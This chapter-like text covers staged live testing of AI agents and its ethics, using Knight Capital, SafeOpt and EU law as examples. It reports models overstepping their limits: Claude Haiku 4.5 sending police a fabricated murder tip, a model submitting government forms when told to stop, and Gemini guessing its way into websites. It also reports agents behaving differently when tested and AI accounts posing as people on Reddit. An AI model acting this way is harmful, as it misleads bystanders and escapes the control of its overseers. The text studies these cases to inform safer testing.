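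For example, the pool may contain $20,000, with $2,000 on each of the two horses. A $1,000 bet on one of them raises its share from 10% to 14.3%, and other bettors can see the change in the odds. Cancelling the bet removes this direct effect. If the chosen horses still end up with a larger average share than their controls over many races, other people must have followed the bet.

Camerer's bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect after he cancelled them was close to zero and not statistically significant. Bettors may still have reacted, with some following the money and others betting against it, so that their reactions roughly offset each other. No backtest could have shown this result, because the records contain no bets placed at random.

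The cancellations made the experiment almost free, but researchers can't copy the method everywhere. A 2010 law prohibits placing orders on US futures exchanges with the intention of cancelling them, so a trial there has to use genuine orders, small enough for the researchers to afford the losses.

Later trials used prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. During the 2000 US presidential election, Rhode and Strumpf made random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for bets on politics. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets. The effect had partly faded after 60 days, but they could still detect it. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to move.

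These results differ, so a reaction measured in one market shouldn't be assumed in another. Such trials can still improve a simulator of the market where they took place. If real prices return to their old level within an hour of a small random order, a simulator in which the change lasts all day is wrong, however realistic its prices look. A simulator that matches the response to small orders may still get the response to large ones wrong, because an order that exhausts the available offers may cause other traders to withdraw.

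## Live tests in stages

A repair for the office agent, such as a rule that the server must confirm a backup before any deletion, eventually needs a trial on the real server. A staged trial limits the damage if the repair fails. The agent starts with no permission to act, and the researchers expand its permissions only when the evidence from one stage justifies the next.

| Stage | What researchers can learn | What they still don't know | Evidence for moving on |
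|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Which action the agent would choose on real inputs | How the world would respond | Harmful proposals are rarer than a limit fixed beforehand |
| Human approval | What follows from the actions a person allows | What would happen without that person | Harmful proposals stay rare, counted before review |
| Reversible actions only | How whole runs unfold with these actions | What the agent would do with full permissions | Staff have undone the actions in practice |
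| Small capped exposure | Whether an intervention changes real outcomes | Very rare harms and effects of scale | The highest plausible harm rate is acceptable at the next stage's size |
| Wider release | Rarer harms and effects of scale | Behaviour in conditions that haven't occurred yet | No further stage, but monitoring continues |

### From proposals to actions

In shadow mode, an agent receives live inputs and researchers record its proposed actions without executing any. They can give the same request to an altered and an unaltered agent and compare the two proposals. For the backup rule, they can count how often the agent proposes to delete a folder that has no backup.

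As in a replay, the comparison is valid for only one action at a time. If an employee lists the largest files while the shadow agent proposes a deletion, the server responds only to the employee's command, so researchers can't observe how the agent's plan would have continued. They also have to restrict what the agent looks up, because even a web request can disclose private data.

With human approval, the agent sees the results of its own actions, but it looks safer than it is because the reviewer blocks harmful proposals. Suppose it proposes a harmful deletion once in 1,000 sessions and the reviewer misses 5% of these. The company then loses data once in 20,000 sessions, and removing the reviewer would make losses twenty times as common. Researchers should therefore decide whether to move to the next stage by counting all the harmful actions the agent proposed, including those the reviewer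 blocked. They can measure the reviewer's miss rate by adding fake harmful proposals that cannot execute.

Researchers can also run a small randomised experiment at this stage by executing a random half of the approved actions and holding back the rest. The difference in outcomes shows the effect of the approved actions, but not the effect the rejected ones would have had.

When the agent is limited to reversible actions, it no longer has to wait for a person, and the real server responds to it throughout the run. But if the agent tries to delete a folder permanently and the server blocks it, the block becomes part of the agent's history. The agent may then give up or look for a way around the restriction, and neither response shows what it would have done with permission. Labels such as "restorable" are also unreliable, so staff should practise the recovery. If 300 representative recovery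 attempts all succeed, the failure rate is probably below 1%.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes similar stages for an agent that responds to network intrusions. Engineers can run a new version in shadow mode beside the active one. The agent gathers information freely, but a second model must check its reasoning before it quarantines an email inbox, and a human analyst must approve before it disconnects a machine. Each proposed action comes with a script for reversing it.

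On recorded attacks, 91% of the agent's alarms were correct. If that held in live use, nine in every hundred automatic quarantines would be mistakes. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no tests of the permission tiers, the reversal scripts or the emergency switch. Their description is also inconsistent, because another passage requires human approval for every infrastructure change. Anyone copying the design would first need to settle whether the agent ever acts alone.

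### How many clean runs are enough?

If each run has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After n clean runs, the upper bound is therefore about 3/n, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

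Runs in shadow mode are harmless because the agent's proposed actions are not carried out, but they can bound only the rate of harmful proposals. Bounding the rate of actual harm requires real actions, and if the true rate is higher than the researchers hope, those actions cause harm during the test.

| True harm rate | Expected harms in 30,000 runs | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Practically zero |
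| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |

The last row shows that even an agent ten times safer than the standard has about a one in four chance of failing the test.

Stopping at the first harm reduces the total damage. If one run in 1,000 causes harm, the trial would end after about 1,000 runs on average. But this works only if someone notices the harm at once. If the agent handles 500 runs a day and employees take two weeks to notice a missing file, the trial continues for another 7,000 runs and causes about seven more losses. Each stage should therefore include a waiting period long enough for slow harms to appear.

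The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose the 30,000 sessions come from 300 offices, and a setting in each office's backup system determines whether deletions there are harmful. Sessions in the same office then succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is closer to 300 than 30,000, and the upper bound is about 1%.

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to size the next stage. After n clean runs, the harm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so another n runs could cause up to three harms on average. If that is acceptable, they can double the total number of runs at each stage, going from 300 to more than 30,000 in seven doublings. If even one harm would be intolerable, they cannot justify the next stage this way.

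### Testing driverless cars by driving them

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

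That figure assumes a perfect record. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and about 96 people would die during the test. Human drivers would cause about as many deaths over that distance, so the test adds deaths only if the cars are worse. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

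Testing the rates of more common events takes much less driving. The fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show the same for reported crashes. But a good crash record doesn't establish the death rate, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still handle a few dangerous situations badly.

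*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, includes an objection to the assumed fleet size. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet that large would make the measurement feasible, but it would already be a wide release, so the results would come too late to help decide whether to allow a wide release.

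Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need simulations, focused tests and pilot studies. They recommend rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. At the time, trained operators nearly always sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. After an operator intervened, developers worked out what the car would have done otherwise. Evaluators face the same problem with an office agent when a reviewer blocks its worst proposals.

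California now issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A regulator can also move a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023, the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

### Random assignment and stopping rules

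A clean record doesn't show that the backup rule prevented data loss, because the company may have bought better backup software in the same month. To separate the two effects, researchers can randomly assign sessions to an agent with the rule or one without it. If sessions could interfere with each other through shared files, researchers should randomly assign whole departments instead.

A comparison of this kind can be costly. Suppose the rule reduces the rate of data loss from 2% to 1% of sessions. Detecting this with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 2,300 independent sessions in each group:

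n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The trial would cause about 46 losses in the group without the rule and 23 in the group with it. Assigning departments instead of sessions would require more sessions.

The researchers can avoid most of these losses by applying the rule everywhere and recording each deletion that the server refuses. If a check confirms that the folder had no backup, the rule has prevented a loss. The researchers can also see what the agent does after a refusal. A randomised group without the rule may still be useful for measuring less serious effects, such as extra work for employees, but a person can approve that group's deletions.

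Researchers should decide in advance when to stop a trial. If they compare two equally good agents at five evenly spaced points and stop whenever the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. A stricter threshold at each point keeps the overall chance of this error at 5%. Repeated checks don't affect the 3/n bound if the first harm always ends the trial, because checking doesn't change the probability of a clean record of a given length.

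Researchers should also be much quicker to stop a trial for harm than for success. A trial of the backup rule might end after one unrecoverable loss, or after three deletions that staff had to reverse, but continue to its planned size even if early results look good. If researchers repair the agent after a failure, they can't count its earlier clean runs as tests of the new version.

Someone outside the experiment should be able to stop it, since the researchers have a reason to wait for one more result. The shutdown mechanism should work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cancelling its access keys, and the agent must not be able to alter it. Staff need to test the mechanism before the trial, including what happens to half-finished actions, because stopping an agent midway through moving a database could leave two incomplete copies.

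### Exploring from a safe starting point

Some live experiments try many settings instead of comparing two. A robotics team may need to find how strongly a drone should correct its position, but a bad setting will crash it. SafeOpt, a method for this problem, starts from a setting already known to be safe and tries only those it predicts, with high confidence, will perform above a safety threshold.

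Let J(a) be the drone's performance at setting a, and J_min the threshold. From the tests so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the performance of every untested setting, with a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) that expresses its uncertainty. SafeOpt allows a setting only if

μ(a) − βσ(a) ≥ J_min

where β determines how cautious the method is. Suppose the threshold is 5 and β is 2. A setting with a predicted performance of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 has a lower bound of 6, so SafeOpt may try it. A setting with a prediction of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 has a lower bound of 4, so SafeOpt rejects it, although its expected performance is better.

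The method narrows the permitted settings to those that might be the best and those whose results might show that further settings are safe. It then tests the one with the most uncertain result. Each result reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the set of permitted settings can grow.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version of SafeOpt on a four-rotor drone. They tuned two numbers that controlled how the drone responded to its position and speed, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. In each test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. After 30 tests, the method had found settings that made the drone move quickly and smoothly, and no test had scored below the threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with an unstable combination.

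Even if each test is unlikely to fail, a failure somewhere in the series can be likely. The drone experiments used β = 2, which under the model gives a setting exactly at the limit about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If all 30 tests were at the limit and independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 50%. Many settings were probably well inside the limit, so the real risk was lower, but one successful series isn't enough to estimate it.

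The predictions also depend on the assumption that similar settings perform similarly. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that performance could differ greatly once a setting changed by 0.05 to 0.1, within a range 0.7 wide. Under a more cautious assumption, each test is informative about fewer neighbouring settings, so the method needs more tests. If performance drops more sharply than assumed, SafeOpt may classify a dangerous setting as safe.

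This assumption is plausible for small changes in a language-model agent's steering strength, and researchers can check it in a sandbox before a live test. It is much less plausible for changes in instructions, because two prompts can look similar to a person and still lead to very different behaviour, as Angell and colleagues' reworded requests did.

SafeOpt is also harder to use when harms are rare. The score from one flight shows roughly how close the drone is to the threshold, but an office agent will almost always finish a session without data loss, whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. SafeOpt would need thousands of sessions at each setting unless researchers found a measure that changes before harm becomes common, such as the probability that the agent proposes to delete a folder without a backup. They can calculate that probability offline.

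The approach suits numerical limits better, such as the largest order a trading agent may place, because potential losses usually grow with the limit. This relationship can still change suddenly when an order uses up all the available offers.

### Knight Capital's staged release

In 2012, Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, released new software in stages and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation.

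The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. It installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg.

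Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg. When the programme opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

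The stages didn't prevent this because Knight installed the new code in stages but didn't introduce real orders gradually. The stock exchange's programme had not yet opened during the installation, so the code received no real orders of the kind it was meant to handle. On 1 August, all eight servers began processing such orders without a small trial. A better first stage would have sent a few small orders through each server and checked that the orders going out matched those coming in.

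Knight also missed warnings. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders, so the account went on to hold billions of dollars in positions.

Staff made the problem worse by trying to roll back the new code while the system was still trading. They removed it from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg began processing orders there too. They should have disconnected the system before looking for the cause. OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which is two thirds as long as Knight's incident lasted.

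Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some people got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones.

Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and based real price quotes on it on Monday morning. The company fixed that system but did not review its controls more broadly. The SEC concluded that a second check of the 2012 installation could have prevented the later loss. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

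### Rules for trading algorithms

EU law now requires many of the precautions that Knight lacked. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), which became Regulation 2017/589, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. These firms must test whether an algorithm behaves as intended, and how it performs under market stress, in an environment separate from live trading. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise its release.

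Before release, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may hold and the number of trading venues it uses. The regulation calls this controlled deployment. A separate rule requires the system to switch itself off after a fixed number of executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on, a control that could have stopped Power Peg early.

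Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. If an independent risk team does the monitoring, it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. The firm needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, though it can't reverse completed trades. At Knight, it would have stopped new positions from building up, but the firm would still have had to sell or buy back the shares it had already traded.

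The regulation requires the limits to be "cautious" but leaves their size to each firm. It also does not specify how many clean trades justify raising them, so a firm still has to estimate how much harm a stage could cause and how much evidence it would provide.

These rules also apply to trading agents built on language models if the agents send orders automatically. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that covers testing, controls on orders and the use of AI. According to a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, firms must retest an algorithm after any modification that may alter its behaviour. Causal interventions are usually meant to alter behaviour, so before steering a live trading agent's activations, a firm would have to test the steered version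 in the separate test environment.

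## Consent, bystanders and the ethics of live experiments

Late in the evening of 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received an anonymous tip about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had made up the tip during an automated test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several other actions that the company's models should not have taken.

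The test required the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about the murder, it found a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website contained no description of a suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields empty. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

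The tip went to spam, so no homicide investigator saw it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the police department's timeline, in which Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (8 October in Anthropic's own report). The department called the delay "unacceptable".

### Who was at risk and what they were owed

Anthropic was studying its model, so nobody in Philadelphia was a subject of the test. The police were bystanders, people affected by an experiment who are neither its subjects nor its investigators. If the tip had passed the spam filter, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and the victim's family might have heard that the case had a new lead.

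None of these people had agreed to the risk. The police had published a form, but it was for people who knew something about a murder. Anthropic could not have asked for permission, because the pages came up at random and nobody knew whom the model would reach. But Anthropic could have drawn the pages before the test and removed those of police forces, courts and hospitals.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That matters for understanding the model, but a detective who received the tip would have had to treat it the same way regardless. Anthropic also describes the impact of the known cases as minimal, but in Philadelphia that was because of the police. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, quotes the department's response that its safeguards had limited the impact but did not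 make a fabricated tip any less serious. An experimenter can't treat a stranger's spam filter as one of the test's precautions.

Because the tip was anonymous, the police could not trace it or question the sender. Only Anthropic could tell them it was false, so it had a duty to do so as soon as it knew. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 passed before Anthropic knew and nine afterwards. To avoid the 72-day delay, Anthropic would have had to check what its agents were sending while the test was running.

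AISI published its account a week after discovering that its agents had targeted strangers during a cyber test. By then it had told GitHub, the platform the agents had used, and worked with it to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users they had dealt with.

### The argument against live tests

An opponent of live tests could argue as follows:

1. A live test puts people at risk who have not agreed to it.
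2. Researchers could often have answered their question offline.
3. Most of the benefit goes to others, mainly the developer and its customers.
4. It is wrong to put people at avoidable risk without their agreement, mainly for the benefit of others.

If all four premises are true, live tests are often wrong, but not always, because researchers can't answer every question offline. The argument therefore supports a presumption against live tests, and researchers have to overcome that presumption in each case.

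Defenders of live tests have two main replies. The first is that some claims about outcomes depend on how real people and systems respond, so no simulator can settle them. The second is that a company that releases an agent without live testing is also running an experiment, on more people and with weaker controls.

### Risk without agreement

People often impose small risks on each other without asking. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to agree, so a lack of consent alone doesn't make a risk wrong. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposes that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving may meet this condition, since most pedestrians also benefit from roads. The Philadelphia police gained little or nothing from Anthropic's test,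 so the comparison with driving doesn't excuse it.

A developer might also point out that the risk to any one bystander is tiny. Suppose an agent visits 10,000 random websites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a harmful submission. Each website's owner faces a risk of only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of them is harmed is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

and the expected number is ten. Philosophers disagree about which of these figures should count. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends judging a risky policy by each person's prospects beforehand. On this view, a vaccine that will certainly harm a few unknown children can be justified to all of them, because each child's prospects are better with it. But the website owners' prospects get slightly worse, unless they benefit from what the test reveals.

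Research ethics has traditionally focused on subjects, whom investigators know and can ask for consent. Computing researchers, however, may affect thousands of strangers through a network. In *The Menlo Report* (2012), published by the US Department of Homeland Security, Dittrich and Kenneally adapted the principles of medical research ethics to this situation. They ask researchers to respect people whom a study affects but does not target, assess harms and benefits systematically, and plan how to respond if harm occurs.

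US federal rules for human research are narrower. They define a human subject, roughly, as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information, so a police officer who reads a false tip doesn't count. They also mostly apply to research with federal funding, so a company that pays for its own tests usually doesn't have to follow them.

An experiment on Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, shows how an ethics committee can overlook the people involved. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would notice security flaws in proposed code changes. They used invented identities to send a few changes to the volunteers and professionals who maintain Linux. Some of these changes fixed a minor bug but introduced a security flaw. The university's ethics committee decided that this was not human research because it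 studied the process of reviewing code. But people do the reviewing, and the researchers had deceived them and used their time.

The risk also extended beyond the reviewers, because a flawed change that became part of Linux could have affected anyone who used a computer running it. Wu and Lu said they had prevented this by pointing out the flaw as soon as a reviewer approved a change, before anyone added it to the code.

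Medical researchers face a similar problem with infections. In 2017, a panel convened by US health agencies considered whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with Zika to test vaccines. A volunteer could consent to a short illness but might infect a pregnant sexual partner, whose baby could then have severe brain damage. The panel concluded that such a trial would be premature, partly because of this risk. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) discuss the case in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later ran a trial with women who were not pregnant. By then the epidemic had faded, so researchers could no longer easily test vaccines on people who caught the virus naturally.

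The same applies to a company that tries out the office agent. It can accept the risk to its own files, but it can't consent on behalf of a client whose only copy of a contract is on the company's server. As with Zika, the company can reduce the risk to bystanders by choosing where to run the trial, for instance by starting with folders that have no client data.

In *Third-Party Risks in Research*, Daniel Hausman (2007) asked whether ethics committees should be responsible for bystanders at all. One reason for doubt is that the law already protects people from careless builders and drivers, so research may not need special rules. But people who seek compensation must first find out who harmed them. The Philadelphia police had no way to learn that an AI company had sent the tip, so they depended on someone checking the test beforehand.

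### Could a safer test have answered the question?

Anthropic's response suggests that its test did not need live access. According to Bot Mutiny, the company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also moved offline some tests that used public websites and stopped running others.

Researchers can use a saved copy of the page to test whether Haiku 4.5 would send a particular form, because they only need to see its next action. If they need the live page, they can let the agent read it and fill in the form while a program outside the agent's control blocks the submission. Telling the agent to stop before submitting is not enough. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first.

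Offline methods are a less convincing replacement when the question is how people will react. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI accounts posed as people including a male rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

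The university's ethics committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The researchers argued that the experiment would be realistic only if people were unaware of it. A researcher read each comment before it was posted. The instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The forum's moderators objected that OpenAI had studied the same question without experimenting on their members. OpenAI had its models write replies to existing posts from the forum and asked human raters how persuasive these were compared with human replies. But raters can find a reply persuasive without changing their own minds.

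A better alternative is to recruit people who agree to take part. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had this information, but the researchers found no clear difference when it did not.

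The Zurich team's draft reports a different result. Posters credited personalised AI comments with changing their minds in 18% of cases and generic ones in 17%, compared with about 3% for human comments, so knowing about the poster apparently made hardly any difference. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they obtained personal information in different ways. But their disagreement is the best argument the Zurich team had, because it suggests that results from consenting volunteers may not hold on a real forum.

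The researchers could still have run the experiment openly by asking the moderators for permission, announcing that for a few months some comments might come from AI, and letting members opt out. People might have read comments more suspiciously, but the effect would have been similar for personalised and generic comments, so the comparison between them would probably still have been valid. The researchers could also have tested whether personal information makes an argument more persuasive without having the AI pose as a rape survivor.

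Agents can also behave differently in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six had lower success rates in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

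This supports the defenders' claim that offline evidence is sometimes insufficient. But the researchers got their real-world evidence from agents already in ordinary use, so they didn't need to expose anyone to a new risk. Researchers who want to know how an existing agent behaves in practice should first look for records of its ordinary use. The case for a live experiment is stronger when they want to know what a change such as the backup rule would do, because no records of the changed agent exist yet.

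### Who benefits

Everyone has an interest in safe AI agents, including the Philadelphia police and the people on the forum. If a live test reveals a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, bystanders may benefit more than they lose. This argument holds only if someone learns from the test and acts on the result.

The Reddit and Linux experiments did badly by this standard. After complaints, the Zurich researchers decided not to publish their results, and Wu and Lu withdrew a paper that a conference had already accepted. Withdrawing a paper may discourage similar experiments, but it can't restore the time or trust that people lost, and it removes much of the benefit that was supposed to justify the risk.

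In April 2021, Linux maintainers stopped accepting code from the University of Minnesota and began checking its past contributions. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board, 2021) describes a review of 435 changes, which found that most were correct and 39 needed fixing. Nearly all of the changes came from honest work unrelated to the experiment, but after the deception the maintainers could no longer assume that.

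Both experiments deceived people to see how they would respond. The Linux researchers had a plan to withdraw any flawed change before it reached users. On Reddit, once someone had read a false story about rape and replied with sympathy, the researchers there could not undo it. But the Linux experiment put more people at risk if its plan failed, because a flaw in Linux could spread to computers around the world.

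*The Menlo Report* recommends that researchers distribute the burdens and benefits of a study fairly. This is a reason to start a live agent test with people who stand to gain from it. The company that will use the office agent should try it on its own departments before letting it contact clients. If the test takes up a stranger's time, the company can also offer to pay for that time.

### Releasing an agent as an experiment

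Suppose an agent harms one in every 1,000 customers, but its developer doesn't know this. If the developer releases it to a million customers, it will harm about 1,000 of them. A trial with 3,000 customers would harm about three and have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If the developer holds the agent back after seeing any harm, the expected total falls from 1,000 to

3 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 53

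This calculation shows that a trial is much better than an untested release, not that the trial is acceptable. The developer could also choose not to release the agent, so it can't justify the trial just by showing that an untested release would be worse. If a sandbox test would have revealed the same flaw, any harm the trial caused was avoidable. The calculation does work as an argument against prohibiting live trials while letting companies release agents without them.

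Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that such tests help the company decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. After release, customers will experience any harm the tests failed to predict, and they may not know that they are providing evidence the tests did not.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2016) argues that introducing a technology people have little experience with is an experiment on society, because nobody can know all its risks before it is in use. He proposes 16 conditions for doing so responsibly. For example, there must be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, someone must monitor the experiment and be able and willing to stop it, and it must grow gradually. Harm should be reversible, and if it can't be, those harmed should receive compensation.

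Anthropic's test on random web pages failed several of these conditions. A saved copy of each page could have provided much of the same information, nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks, and the police did not know a test was taking place.

Van de Poel's conditions for consent are more practical than asking every affected person to sign a form. People should be told about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. A company can't get a signature from everyone its office agent might email, but it can tell its clients about the trial and keep the agent away from the files of any client who objects. Approval by a public body also gives some protection to people nobody can identify in advance, although it doesn't give them the right to refuse.

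### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets rules under which developers can test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or grade students.

The developer must submit a testing plan to the national authority that supervises such products. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The developer can extend it by another six months after explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test. The developer must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the risk, or else suspend or end the test.

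Article 61 requires informed consent before anyone takes part. Participants must receive clear information about the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Law enforcement bodies can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved.

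People must also be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, and participants must be told how to request this. For example, if a hiring system wrongly ranks an applicant last, a recruiter can ignore the ranking and read her application. But reversing the ranking no longer helps her if the company has already given the job to someone else.

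This condition is better suited to systems that advise people than to agents that act. Nobody can disregard an email that an agent has already sent to the applicant's current employer, who may not have known she was looking for another job. To satisfy the condition, a developer would probably have to require a person's approval for such actions, or restrict the agent to actions that staff have undone in practice.

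The Act also protects participants better than bystanders. It defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and only subjects have to consent. In the hiring example, the applicant would have to consent, but the employer who receives the email would not. An authority can still consider the employer's interests when it reviews the plan.

Many agent tests fall outside Article 60 because the agent isn't legally high-risk. An agent that tidies folders or fills in forms on random websites usually wouldn't count as high-risk, even if its mistakes could be serious. A test like the one that produced the police tip probably wouldn't have needed approval under Article 60, even if Anthropic had run it in Europe.

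After a listed high-risk system is released, organisations that use it to make decisions about people have to inform them but no longer need their consent. A job applicant therefore has a stronger right to refuse during a six-month trial than once the product is on sale. This makes sense if the trial has shown that the product works, but much less sense if the developer has skipped the trial.

In 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the Act's general duties for high-risk systems. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*National Law Review*, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier date is 16 months after the original one. Developers have more time to prepare, but people will encounter high-risk systems on the market for longer before the duties protect them.

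The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendment also extended Article 60's testing rules to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, and kept the conditions on consent and reversible decisions. For products that can physically injure someone, the reversibility condition protects less than it seems to, because a surgeon can disregard a device's recommendation but can't undo a cut the device has already made.

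### Telling the people affected

Laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to tell the authorities, not the people affected. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit starting in January 2027. Both laws concern severe dangers, so a false tip that ended up in a spam folder would be very unlikely to require a report.

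Data protection law goes further but covers only personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that discovers a breach generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also tell those people without undue delay. These duties could apply if an agent copied a customer database, but not if it only wasted a detective's time.

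Such deadlines start when the organisation learns of the incident. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the Philadelphia tip, the police would have known about it six days earlier, after 75 days instead of 81. A deadline can even discourage a company from looking for incidents it would have to report. Notification rules therefore need to include a duty to monitor.

Testers also decide which incidents the public hears about. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it, and said the model had stopped each time. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but argued it showed the need for independent verification.

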